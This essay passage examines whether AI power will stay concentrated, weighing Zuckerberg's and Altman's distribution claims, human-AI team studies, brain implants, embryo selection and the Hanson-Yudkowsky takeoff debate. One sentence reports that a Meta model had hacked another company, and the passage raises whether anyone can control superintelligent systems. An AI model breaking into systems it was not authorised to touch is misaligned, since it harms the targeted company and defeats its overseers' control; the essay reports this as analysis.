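Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, revived the idea in July 2025 in *Personal Superintelligence*. He promised everyone a superintelligent assistant that knows them well and helps them pursue their own goals, and contrasted this with automating all valuable work centrally and leaving humanity to live on a dole.

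A year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg made the promise the basis of a theory of safety. He argued that no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, because people's values conflict and it would have to put some ahead of others. He proposed that people with competing interests check one another instead. For example, someone who alone had a superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when in the wrong, but he expects that justice would be fairer than it is now if everyone had one.

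The lawyer example works only if the lawyers are about equally good. Meta plans a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. If an extra million dollars of computing buys a better legal argument, the richer side still has an advantage in court, though that advantage may be larger or smaller than the one money buys today.

Platformer also objected that Zuckerberg treats safety as a question of who holds power, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control the systems. Chan and Ortutay (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's own models had hacked another company. Alexander had made much the same objection to Altman and Musk, saying that they kept discussing who would use a superintelligence as if it were an ordinary tool.

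In 2015, Altman described wide distribution of AI as a source of safety, but his position had changed by June 2025. In *The Gentle Singularity*, he still wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated", but only after researchers had solved the alignment problem of getting AI to reliably act on what people collectively want over the long term.

Fortune (2025) took the essay's title as a sign that Altman expected a slow, or at least slowish, takeoff. The progress he describes is smooth but may not be slow, since he considers what would happen if AI did a decade of research in a year, or even a month. He expects people to adapt because they are "capable of adapting to almost anything". His historical example, the change in jobs after the Industrial Revolution, took generations.

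The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to expect enough time. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as earlier technologies did. In a 2026 keynote, published online as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), Narayanan gives the example of electric factories. Owners first replaced their steam engines with electric generators and gained little. It took 40 years to work out that electric power can go wherever a factory needs it, and to rearrange the building, the training and the labour laws accordingly. He thinks the equivalent reorganisation for AI has barely started, even in software engineering.

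Narayanan attaches a condition much like Alexander's. The framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for instance because AI improves itself. This doesn't worry him much, because AI is still much better at work that a computer can check than at creative work, and because many obstacles lie outside the laboratory. New medical treatments, for example, often need clinical trials that last 10 to 15 years.

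Slow adoption protects most people's jobs better than it protects the balance of power, because an AI company can use its own system for research without waiting for hospitals and factories to reorganise. Slow adoption could even widen the gap in power if the company learned to use new models within weeks while everybody else took years.

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (*Science*, 2026), James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas reject the idea of a lone superintelligence for a different reason. They argue that every earlier explosion of intelligence came from new ways for minds to work together, such as language, writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next one to come from billions of people and even more AI agents working in shifting "centaur" teams, where one person may direct many agents or one AI may serve many people.

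Part of their evidence comes from how models work through hard problems. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B produce something like a debate among several perspectives, and amplifying this debate improves accuracy. The behavior emerged when developers rewarded correct answers, though nobody had trained the models to debate.

This is evidence that good reasoning has a social structure, but it is little evidence of who would hold power. A debate among a thousand perspectives can take place on one company's computers and serve that company's ends. Evans and colleagues observe that a corporation or a state acts as a single agent although it contains many people. They also describe a Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts without understanding what the accounts did for the economy. The system was more intelligent than the scribe, who had a place in it but no obvious say over where the grain went.

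Evans and colleagues want institutions in which AI systems with different owners and values audit one another, because they do not expect balance to arise automatically. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm. Their example of failure is a financial regulator that sends business graduates with spreadsheets to investigate collusion between AI trading systems.

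### Whether a person still improves on the AI

All these proposals assume that a person working with AI can do something worthwhile that the AI can't do as well alone. Otherwise users might own or command their systems but would add nothing to the work.

Chess was long the favourite example. In a 2005 freestyle tournament, where teams could combine any people with any computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary PCs beat teams that included grandmasters to win. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Garry Kasparov (2010) attributed their win to their skill at managing the programs. He concluded that weak players with a good process could beat both a strong computer alone and strong players with a worse process.

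Chess programs then kept improving. By 2014, a grandmaster using an older program had lost heavily to a newer program playing alone, in the match that Grace's reading group discussed. In correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days before each move, nearly all games at the highest level now end in draws, so human skill rarely changes the result.

Why would a person's help stop helping? Suppose a person checks an AI's answers and can overrule them. The AI is right with probability $a$. The person corrects a wrong answer with probability $c$ and spoils a right one with probability $s$. Together they are right with probability

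$$a(1-s) + (1-a)c,$$

which is better than the AI alone only if

$$\frac{c}{s} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Suppose a person checks an AI's answers, and corrects 30% of the wrong ones but changes 5% of the right ones to wrong ones. If the AI is right 70% of the time, the pair is right 75.5% of the time. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the pair is right only about 92% of the time. The person's skill is the same in both cases, but with the better AI there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to spoil. To avoid lowering the accuracy of an AI that is right 99% of the time, the person would have to be at least 99 times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

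Experiments fit this pattern fairly well. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 of them. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. Where people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. Where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

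The losses came mainly from tasks where someone had to make a decision. Tasks such as writing showed a small gain, but too few experiments covered them to be sure the gain was real. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023, so most used AI far weaker than today's. A person who checks an answer in a laboratory also has less to contribute than one who runs a long project.

In a later study, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, against 74% for those with only ordinary resources. Access to GPT-4 barely improved the doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

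A better procedure recovers much of this loss. *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested one in which a clinician and an AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two opinions. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, against 75% with ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not reliably different from the clinicians who worked with it, so there was no evidence that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

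The gap between AI and doctors working without it has become wide. In October 2026, Microsoft AI reported in *Building Medical Superintelligence* that its diagnostic system was right on 83% of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%. These scores compare doctors against the AI, so they don't measure how well a doctor would do with it, or whether a doctor would catch any of its errors on the 17% of hard cases it got wrong.

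Such results can go out of date quickly, as in software engineering. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced developers, who worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

METR repeated the experiment with later tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR thought the real gain was probably larger, because the developers who benefited most from AI were harder to recruit. Many developers no longer wanted to take part if it meant doing half their tasks without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without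 it. Because the trials compared developers with and without AI, they don't show how AI would have performed alone.

### Experts and novices

Distributed augmentation requires people to gain comparable ability, so it matters who gains most. In several early studies, weaker workers did. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer support agents who got an AI system that suggested replies. Agents resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. Novices and low-skilled agents resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained very little. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested consultants on business tasks that suited GPT-4 and found that work quality rose 43% for those who started below average and 17% for those who started above.

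AI tools can also widen the gap between stronger and weaker performers. Otis and colleagues (2023) gave Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI adviser. Those whose businesses had been doing well performed about 15% better, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

A likely explanation is that the support agents could use most suggestions as they stood. The AI's suggestions reflected what good agents already knew, so they helped those agents little. A business owner gets all kinds of advice and has to judge which parts suit the business, and people who judge badly may be worse off with more advice. Altman similarly predicts in his essay that specialists who adopt AI will probably stay well ahead of beginners.

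As AI takes over whole projects, more of the work left for people is choosing and judging, which may favour experts. If AI becomes good at choosing too, the difference between experts and novices could shrink again because neither would add much. These experiments all gave everyone the same AI, so they don't measure the gap between a member of the public and an AI company's staff, who may have a better system and far more computing power to run it.

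### What people still contribute

Narayanan divides software work into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintenance and accountability for the result. He estimates that coding is perhaps a third of the work. If AI did that third instantly, people would do all the work that still took time, so their share of the hours would rise.

Hours are a misleading measure of what people contribute, though. It's better to ask how much worse the result would be without them, and by that measure their contribution shrinks whenever AI learns to do another part of the job. People still contribute a lot to AI research, where OpenAI's agents often need steering. But we can no longer assume that deciding what to do next will remain a human job, since Anthropic's model could often improve on its researchers' worst choices.

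AI agents' unreliability slows the decline. AI as Normal Technology found that agents' accuracy rose dramatically over about two years, while their reliability rose only five or ten percentage points. If an agent with 70% accuracy always succeeds on the same 70% of tasks, a company can give it those tasks and leave the rest to people, but if it fails unpredictably, somebody has to check everything. Narayanan therefore expects agents that collaborate with people to do better, for now, than agents that replace them. In slides for the World Bank, he predicts that most future tasks will consist of specifying what AI should do and controlling it.

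Weston and Foerster (2025) argue in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* that AI companies should aim specifically to build systems that do research with people, from the first idea to the experiment, and to improve the human researchers' abilities along with the AI's. They think this is safer and easier to achieve than AI that improves itself. It may stop being easier once waiting for people is the slowest part of the research, and a company in a race would then have a strong reason to leave them out.

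Even someone who adds nothing to the thinking may contribute in other ways. People have goals, and an AI that is better than its user at reaching a goal still has to get one from somewhere. People also own land, shares and computers, and courts and officials recognise their signatures. Many jobs still need people in person. A drug trial, for example, may need thousands of volunteers and the staff to look after them.

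How much power these give depends on other people and on technology. Property and legal authority give power only while courts, police and armies enforce them. Chan and colleagues warn that automating important functions of the state could reduce the number of people whose cooperation a ruler needs. Altman expects robots to eventually run the whole supply chain for making more robots, from mines to factories, which would remove much of the bargaining power people get from physical work. Goals are harder to replace but easy to influence. Altman gives social media feeds as an example of AI that exploits people's short-term preferences against their long-term ones.

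Zuckerberg argues that people will still have jobs because computing power will always be finite. Even if AI were better at everything, it might make more sense to use that power for valuable inventions than for work that people can do. But a person can have a job without much influence over whoever owns the computers.

### Wide use and wide power

Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does all the heavy lifting. The comparison also applies to ownership, though he does not pursue this. The company that owns the crane decides where the load goes and can give the controls to someone else.

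Most people who use AI depend on a provider that can raise the price, limit use, close their account, or replace the model with a weaker one. Meta's planned private mode, in which even Meta can't see a user's information, would protect people from surveillance but wouldn't stop Meta from ending the service. Models that anyone can download and run are the main exception, though Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* lists the loss of gatekeeping as one of their drawbacks. Users had no vote on Meta's decisions about releasing such models. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2025 letter that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, and in 2026 he said it would soon release some open models again.

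A provider can also keep its best system for itself. Zuckerberg calls this the most dangerous scenario and concedes that distribution alone may not prevent it. A self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of each gigawatt of power. At that efficiency, a system with just over 1% of the world's computing power would have more intelligence than all other AI systems combined.

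He answers that companies should let AI direct enough computing power towards improving itself to stay competitive, and commit the large majority to people's own goals. If the split is 10% to 90% and only the self-improving system has the hundredfold gain, its 10% does eleven times as much work as the people's 90%. The larger share keeps its advantage only if the agents that people use also get the improvements soon.

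The speed of takeoff therefore matters even if a company eventually shares everything. If it releases each improvement to the public six months after starting to use it, its customers are in the same position as a rival six months behind. At today's pace of improvement, the company's own AI is about 2.5 times as efficient as its customers' AI, and the gap grows as the doubling time gets shorter.

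## Augmenting brains and genes

Most improvements to people's own brains would be harder to take away than access to an AI tool. They would also take longer to arrive, because most depend on clinical trials, surgery or children growing up.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A *brain-computer interface* records brain activity and turns it into commands for a machine. The most precise kind uses electrodes that a surgeon places in the brain. When a paralysed person tries to speak, the motor cortex still produces commands for the lips, tongue and larynx. The muscles don't respond properly, but the electrodes can detect the commands. In News India Times' *She lost her voice*, the neurosurgeon Matthew Willsey compares the process to dictating a message to a phone, with neural activity in place of sound.

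*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed a 45-year-old man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. Every 80 milliseconds, a neural network estimates which speech sound he is attempting, and a language model finds the most likely words in a vocabulary of 125,000. Over nearly two years he used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours, communicated almost two million words, and kept a full-time job. When he repeated set sentences, the latest decoder got more than 99% of the words right. In everyday use he rated 53% of his sentences as perfect straight away and 92% as at least mostly correct.

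His average speed was 56 words per minute. In a related trial, two participants typed by attempting finger movements, and the faster one reached a top speed of 22 words per minute, according to Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026). Participants with implants from Elon Musk's company Neuralink have typed at up to 40, according to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026). The other figures in this table come from the review *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

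| Method | Words per minute |
|---|---|
| Implant, attempted typing | 22 |
| Able-bodied person typing on a phone | 36 |
| Implant, imagined finger movements (Neuralink) | 40 |
| Implant, attempted speech, everyday use | 56 |
| Implant, attempted speech, vocabulary of 1,024 words | 78 |
| Ordinary conversation | 160 |

Implants do better at moving a cursor. An able-bodied person with a mouse conveys about 8 to 10 bits of information per second. The man with ALS managed 2.9, but Tesla North reports that one Neuralink participant passed 10 within a week, slightly exceeding normal ability on this measure.

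That is still a long way from making anyone smarter. These implants read commands that a healthy body already carries out, so a healthy person would undergo brain surgery and gain only a way to communicate that is slower than talking. To raise ability above normal, an implant would probably have to read thoughts before they become sentences, or put information into the brain in a form it can use. None of these trials attempts either. Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from implants, because the eyes already send the brain about ten million bits per second and the hard part is making sense of them. A faster connection might help someone direct AI agents, but agents can now work for hours on one short instruction, so the speed of giving instructions seldom limits people.

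Few people have implants of any kind. Neuralink operated on its first patient in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. In July 2024, Musk had predicted about a thousand by 2026, according to Clubic's *Elon Musk promet de rendre la vue aux aveugles*. By November 2026 the number had passed 30, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, the stage that can support an application to sell a device. The implant remains investigational, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (2026). The trial will follow participants for 24 months after surgery (AiSeek, *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial*, 2026).

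China has moved faster. Qazinform's *China greenlights world's first invasive brain implant* reports that the country's regulator approved an implant called NEO after 36 procedures. In July 2026, a patient in Shanghai became the first person to receive a commercially approved one (China Daily, *BCI implant offers hope to paralyzed patients*, 2026). NEO's official description includes the words "Hand Motor Augmentation", but the device helps people with spinal injuries grasp objects with a powered glove. The American company Paradromics (2026) also says it wants to "restore and enhance" human capabilities, but its first participant has a motor neuron disease that makes her speech hard to understand.

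If the number of Neuralink users doubled every year, starting from 30, it would reach a million after 15 years and a billion after 25. Surgeons would also be scarce. Willsey's operation took four hours, and the world has roughly 50,000 neurosurgeons. If each of them did 250 such operations a year and nothing else, they would need 80 years to treat a billion people. Neuralink already uses a robot to insert the electrodes, so 80 years might be far too pessimistic, but somebody would still have to build and staff the clinics.

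### Choosing among embryos

Fertility clinics can already test the DNA of embryos before choosing one to implant. A *polygenic score* adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or IQ. Parents who choose the embryo with the highest score can expect a gain, compared with an average embryo from the same batch, of

$$\text{gain} = m_n \times s.$$

Here $m_n$ is the expected value of the best of $n$ random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations, and $s$ is the spread of predicted scores among sibling embryos. For five embryos $m_n$ is 1.16, and for ten it is 1.54. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, so a score that explains a share $R^2$ of the differences in IQ gives

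$$s = 15\sqrt{R^2/2}.$$

The division by two is there because the genetic variance among siblings is only half that of the whole population.

The American company Nucleus Genomics launched a new intelligence score in September 2026. According to Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026), the company says its score explains about 19% of the variance in cognitive ability between siblings. Putting 0.19 into the formula gives a spread of 4.6 points, so the best of ten embryos has an expected gain of $1.54 \times 4.6$, or about 7 points. Nucleus advertises "14 IQ points", which is the expected gap between the best and worst of the ten. Parents without the score would not deliberately pick the worst embryo, so 7 is the relevant number. With five embryos, a typical yield, the expected gain is about 5 points.

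Other estimates differ mainly in how much of the variance they assume a score can explain. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) assumed a much better predictor than anyone had at the time. *Screening human embryos for polygenic traits has limited utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) tested an existing score on simulated embryos. The online essay *Embryo selection* and The Infinitesimal's *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* both estimated the most that common variants could achieve, but the second used data from siblings and got a lower maximum.

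| Estimate | Variance explained | Spread among siblings | Gain from the best of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, future predictor | 50% | 7.5 points | 11.5 points |
| *Embryo selection*, ceiling | 33% | 6 points | 9 points |
| Nucleus, 2026 | 19% | 4.6 points | 7 points |
| The Infinitesimal, ceiling | 14% | 4 points | 6 points |
| Karavani and colleagues, 2019 score | 4% | 2.2 points | about 3 points |

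Nucleus's result is above one of the two ceilings, which looks suspicious. This may be partly because Nucleus corrected its figure for the unreliability of the short reasoning test it used, while the 14% appears to be uncorrected. The correction is reasonable if the aim is to predict ability rather than a test score, but it depends on knowing how unreliable the test is.

Geneticists also worry that the scores count family advantages as genetic. This happens when a variant is common in families that are well off for other reasons and the score is built from unrelated people. In an article from UC Davis, Emily Merchant describes a score for years of education that explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. Astral Codex Ten's *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* argues that companies should therefore test their scores within families.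 Nucleus did this with about 40,000 siblings, which answers much of the objection, but all of them had European ancestry, and the education score in Merchant's example explains almost nothing among people of colour.

Even an accurate average predicts little about one child. Karavani and colleagues looked at real families with up to 20 grown children and found that the child with the highest score for height was the tallest in only a quarter of them. For IQ, they calculated that even a prediction that captured everything heritable about the trait would be uncertain by 13 to 19 points in either direction. An advertising watchdog told Nucleus in September to stop implying that it can accurately identify the smartest embryo, and the company said it would appeal. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises clinics not to use polygenic screening yet.

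Choosing from more embryos helps surprisingly little. The best of 1,000 is only about twice as far above average as the best of ten. Karavani and colleagues estimate 1.7 times, using an approximate formula. The number of parents who take part matters more. About one American birth in forty follows IVF, so if all of those children gained 5 IQ points, their generation's average would rise by less than 0.2 points. If every child in the generation gained 7 points, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145, which might noticeably speed up science.

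A more powerful version would select repeatedly without waiting for children to grow up. *Iterated embryo selection*, an encyclopedia entry, describes how laboratories would choose the best embryos, turn their stem cells into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and choose again. Several generations would take a fraction of one childhood, and the gain could in theory be several standard deviations, which for IQ means 45 points or more. The main obstacle is making eggs and sperm from human embryonic stem cells. Another problem is that researchers fit the scores to people alive today, and nobody knows how well the scores would predict the abilities of someone whose combination of variants is far from any living person's.

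### Editing genes

Unlike selection, which can only choose among the parents' variants, editing can change them. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, and a Chinese court later sent him to prison. His edits targeted one gene, but intelligence depends on thousands of variants. Even the largest common ones seem to add about half an IQ point each, so matching Nucleus's 7 points would take at least fourteen successful edits and probably many more.

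Editing also requires better knowledge than selection does. Neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, so a score can work well by tracking a harmless variant that sits next to the one that matters, but editing the harmless variant would achieve nothing. Each additional edit also adds another chance of damaging some other part of the genome.

Editing adults' genes would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Doctors already treat sickle cell disease by editing a patient's blood stem cells outside the body, and in 2025 a team in Philadelphia treated a baby with an editor they designed in about six months for his mutation. That treatment corrected a single genetic error in the liver, which absorbs the particles that carry the editor fairly easily. To change adult intelligence, a treatment would have to reach billions of neurons and make many changes in each. Even then it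 might do little, since many of the relevant genes probably act while the brain is growing. Animal experiments could test whether such a treatment would work, but there is no human evidence that it would.

### Copying a mind

*Whole brain emulation* would augment people by moving a mind onto a computer. Researchers would scan a preserved brain in enough detail to identify every neuron and connection, work out how each one behaves, and run the resulting model. A faithful model would think and remember as the original person did.

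In 2024 scientists completed a map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. An emulation also needs more than a wiring map. Biologists have had a map of a roundworm's 302 neurons since 1986, but for decades they couldn't reproduce the worm's behaviour from it, because it doesn't show how strongly each connection acts or how connections change with experience. Nobody has a good basis for saying when a human emulation will be possible.

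The first successful brain emulation might start a takeoff by itself. Suppose a company emulates a good AI researcher and has enough computers to run 10,000 copies at ten times human speed. It immediately has the labour of 100,000 trained researchers, and it can make another copy in minutes rather than the 25 or so years it takes to produce a human researcher. The copies could then work on making emulations cheaper to run, which would allow more copies. This is the same loop as the one for AI, and it has the same limits. For example, a three-month training run would feel like two and a half years to a researcher who thinks ten times as fast. Hanson has guessed that an economy of emulations might double every month or so.

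Whether these copies would count as augmented people may depend on who controls the computers they run on. A person who moved to her own computer and paid for its electricity would have gained a great deal. A copy on a company's servers would be worse off than an ordinary employee, because the company could pause it, duplicate it without asking, or restore an earlier, more cooperative version. Partial success could also lead to a powerful AI that isn't a copy of anyone, if brain scans revealed enough about how neurons learn well before a faithful emulation was ready.

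### One, five and twenty years

The following estimates are rough and leave out any help from AI. They assume that work on each method continues from where it stood in late 2026.

| Route | What takes longest | Time until many adults benefit | Could it matter in a takeoff of 1, 5 or 20 years? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implants that exceed normal ability | Discovering what they should do, then trials and surgery | 15 years or more | Only 20 |
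| Embryo selection | Growing up | At least 21 years | Barely, even in 20 |
| Iterated embryo selection | Making eggs and sperm, then growing up | 30 years or more | No |
| Gene editing in adults | Reaching the brain, then trials | 15 years or more, if it works | Perhaps 20 |
| Whole brain emulation | Scanning and modelling | Unknown | Unknown |

A five-year takeoff is too short for any augmentation route with a known duration. If AI reached human level tomorrow and took five years to go far beyond it, the only widespread augmentation in that period would come from AI tools. Most published forecasts of takeoff length are much shorter than twenty years.

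The table counts from the start of the takeoff, and people can start earlier. But a child conceived in December 2026 won't turn 20 until 2047, and will be a baby if a superhuman AI researcher arrives during 2027, as several forecasters expect. Embryo selection could have produced many adults by now only if parents had begun around 2005, before any useful score existed.

### What AI could speed up

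One objection to these estimates is that AI would accelerate medicine too. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could speed up the development of brain-computer interfaces, which is plausible. How much it would help depends on which part of the work is slow.

Design is the easiest part of augmentation to accelerate. Suppose an implant for healthy people would need five years of design, five of trials and approval, and ten for surgeons to reach a few million users. If AI makes design ten times as fast, the total falls from 20 years to 15.5. Covid-19 vaccines also took much longer to test and distribute than to design. Moderna settled the design of its vaccine within about two days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorised it eleven months later, and vaccinating half the world's population took about another year.

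Trials could become smaller if AI predicted side effects well, but some effects on the body take time to appear. A few weeks after Neuralink's first operation, some of the electrode threads pulled out of the patient's brain, and the company had to change its software to restore his control of the cursor. Testing whether an implant lasts five years takes five years, unless a simulation of the brain is good enough to replace the test. Robots could relieve the shortage of surgeons, though factories would first have to make them. Regulatory delays are the most flexible because governments can decide to shorten them, as they did in the pandemic. But governments have less reason to do so for healthy people seeking cognitive enhancement than for people who might otherwise die. However much AI improves embryo selection, the children must still grow up, and that delay is much harder to shorten.

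Whole brain emulation might gain the most from AI, since much of the remaining work is analysing images and writing software. It also doesn't require waiting for children to grow up or operating on living people. That makes it the form of augmentation most likely to keep pace with a fast takeoff, but it could also concentrate power, since a company with a single scan could run many copies of one person.

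A superintelligent AI might eventually overcome all of these delays. By then, though, the takeoff would be over, and whoever controlled the AI could decide whom to augment and by how much.

### Augmenting people first

If augmentation can't keep up with AI, people could hold AI back until augmentation catches up. Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares have argued for a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI, and they see making people smarter as one of the better uses of the time. Their reason is safety, as they think nobody alive can make a superintelligent AI reliably share human aims and that people get only one real attempt. Much more intelligent people might solve the problem, or at least recognise when they hadn't. They would also start out with human motives, which nobody has to program. The idea has a long history at MIRI. *New Paper*, the institute's 2013 post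 about Shulman and Bostrom's work, described iterated embryo selection as strategically important for "Friendly AI", MIRI's name for AI with good aims.

This proposal would delay a takeoff but leave its speed uncertain. If governments stopped AI research for twenty years while chips kept getting cheaper, the takeoff that followed could be much faster. If the price of computing halved every two and a half years, it would fall 256-fold over those twenty years. A halt would therefore have to restrict chips as well, which Yudkowsky accepts. Every country able to build advanced AI would also have to maintain the halt through several changes of government. Shulman and Bostrom expected ordinary embryo selection to have "significant (but likely not drastic) impacts" over fifty years. A halt that relied on it might have to last that long, so supporters of the proposal have good reason to prefer methods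 that work on adults.

More intelligent people might also build dangerous AI sooner. Yudkowsky answers that they would understand the danger better, but the present evidence for this is weak. AI companies already employ some of the most able people in the world, many of whom disagree with him about the risk. A much larger increase in intelligence might settle the disagreement, or the disagreement might come from incentives, which augmentation doesn't remove. People also might not keep ordinary human motives after large changes to their brains.

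The safety argument for augmentation needs only a few thousand exceptional researchers, so augmentation could achieve its safety aim and still produce the "sinister elite" that Vinge's reviewer warned about. Access to embryo selection is already unequal. It requires IVF, which many people can't afford, and companies have mostly developed and tested their scores on people of European descent. *Is Your Embryo Harvard Material?* (Fechtel, 2026) criticises screening companies for pressing parents to help their children compete from the beginning of life. Governments could pay for everyone to have the treatment, as many already do for vaccines, but the first children to benefit would probably still come from rich families in rich countries.

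The importance of this inequality depends on the size of the gain. With a 7-point average advantage, a randomly chosen selected child would outscore a randomly chosen unselected one about 63% of the time, and the two groups would overlap so much that neither seems likely to rule the other through ability alone. With a 45-point advantage, the figure would be about 98%. Yudkowsky's plan requires something closer to the larger gain, which would be dangerous to give to only one country or class.

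## Whether a lead stays with one actor

Brain implants and genetic changes would come too late for most takeoffs, so the spread of power would depend mainly on the spread of AI itself. The leader's advantage depends on both its lead time and the time software efficiency takes to double. If both times halved, the advantage would stay the same. Even in a very fast takeoff, rivals could stay close to the leader if ideas leaked within days, but could fall too far behind to catch up if the leader kept its ideas secret.

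### The 2008 debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for weeks about how far one such laboratory could get by itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts, most of them from late 2008.

Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, that has found a set of tools useful for improving one another. It sells almost nothing, uses each improvement to make the next, and emerges only when its costs are low enough for it to take over most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

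The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. In 1962 Engelbart published a plan to raise human intellect with computers, and he later ran a team that built tools to help it build better tools. In 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But the tools never made his team radically productive, even at improving the tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a good tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users.

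Hanson listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the others. The gap grows if earlier wins help a competitor win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if competitors need one another's products, share technical standards, or can find out what the others are doing. He thought farming and industry had spread more evenly than the earliest forms of life because information had come to leak much more easily, and he expected this to continue.

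Yudkowsky accepted the list but added *recursivity*, or how quickly a competitor's output feeds into its own next improvement. In his view, recursivity and the advantage from earlier wins explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart's team did not. A mouse makes a programmer slightly faster but no better at inventing the next device. An AI that redesigned its own thinking would get better at making the next improvement, so Yudkowsky believed that one project with a few deep insights could outrun the rest of the world. Hanson did not see why AIs should accumulate advantages any faster than human teams with tools. He also thought an AI would need more knowledge than one project could easily produce, and that projects would gain by trading it.

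Much of what has happened since fits Hanson's view. The leading models needed trillions of words of text and huge numbers of chips, and no small team with a clever idea has built one alone. Ideas also spread quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small group of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, and some trained theirs with several times less computing power.

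Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality. One basic design, the transformer, now writes software, diagnoses illnesses and suggests experiments, and developers did not have to assemble it from thousands of specialised tools. A company could also gather the necessary knowledge easily, copying most of it from the internet without trading with anybody. AI now writes most of the code at the company that makes Claude, a kind of recursion that Engelbart's tools never had.

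But this evidence comes almost entirely from years when people did most of the research. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what happens after AI takes over the research, and that period has barely begun.

### Three loops with different owners

An AI developer relies on other companies for its chips, and how much this matters depends on what AI is improving. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes three feedback loops: AI can improve software, improve chip technology, and, with the help of robots, build more chips.

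| Loop | Main delay on each pass | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Possible gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | $10^{12}$ |
| Chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make new chips | 65% | $10^{6}$ |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | 80% | $10^{5}$, using energy captured on Earth |

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call these numbers very rough, and the numbers leave out regulation and war. The 50% for software is a little below the 60% that Davidson and Houlden gave for a very similar question.

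The slowest loop is the one most likely to accelerate, because doubling the number of robots and factories should at least double what they can build, and any improvement in robot design adds to that. Research on computing hardware has also had high returns. Each doubling of that research has yielded about five doublings in the computing power a dollar buys, although this ratio will fall as chips approach their physical limits.

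The software loop would probably start first, because AI companies can automate their own work most easily. The other loops would then add to it:

- *Software alone.* This needs only AI researchers, algorithms and existing chips, so it could happen inside one company. Forethought thinks the United States is the most likely place, with power concentrated among the owners of the chips and algorithms.
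- *Software and chip technology.* The chance that this combination accelerates is about 75%. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would also have a share of the power, because they make the chips or the machines that produce them.
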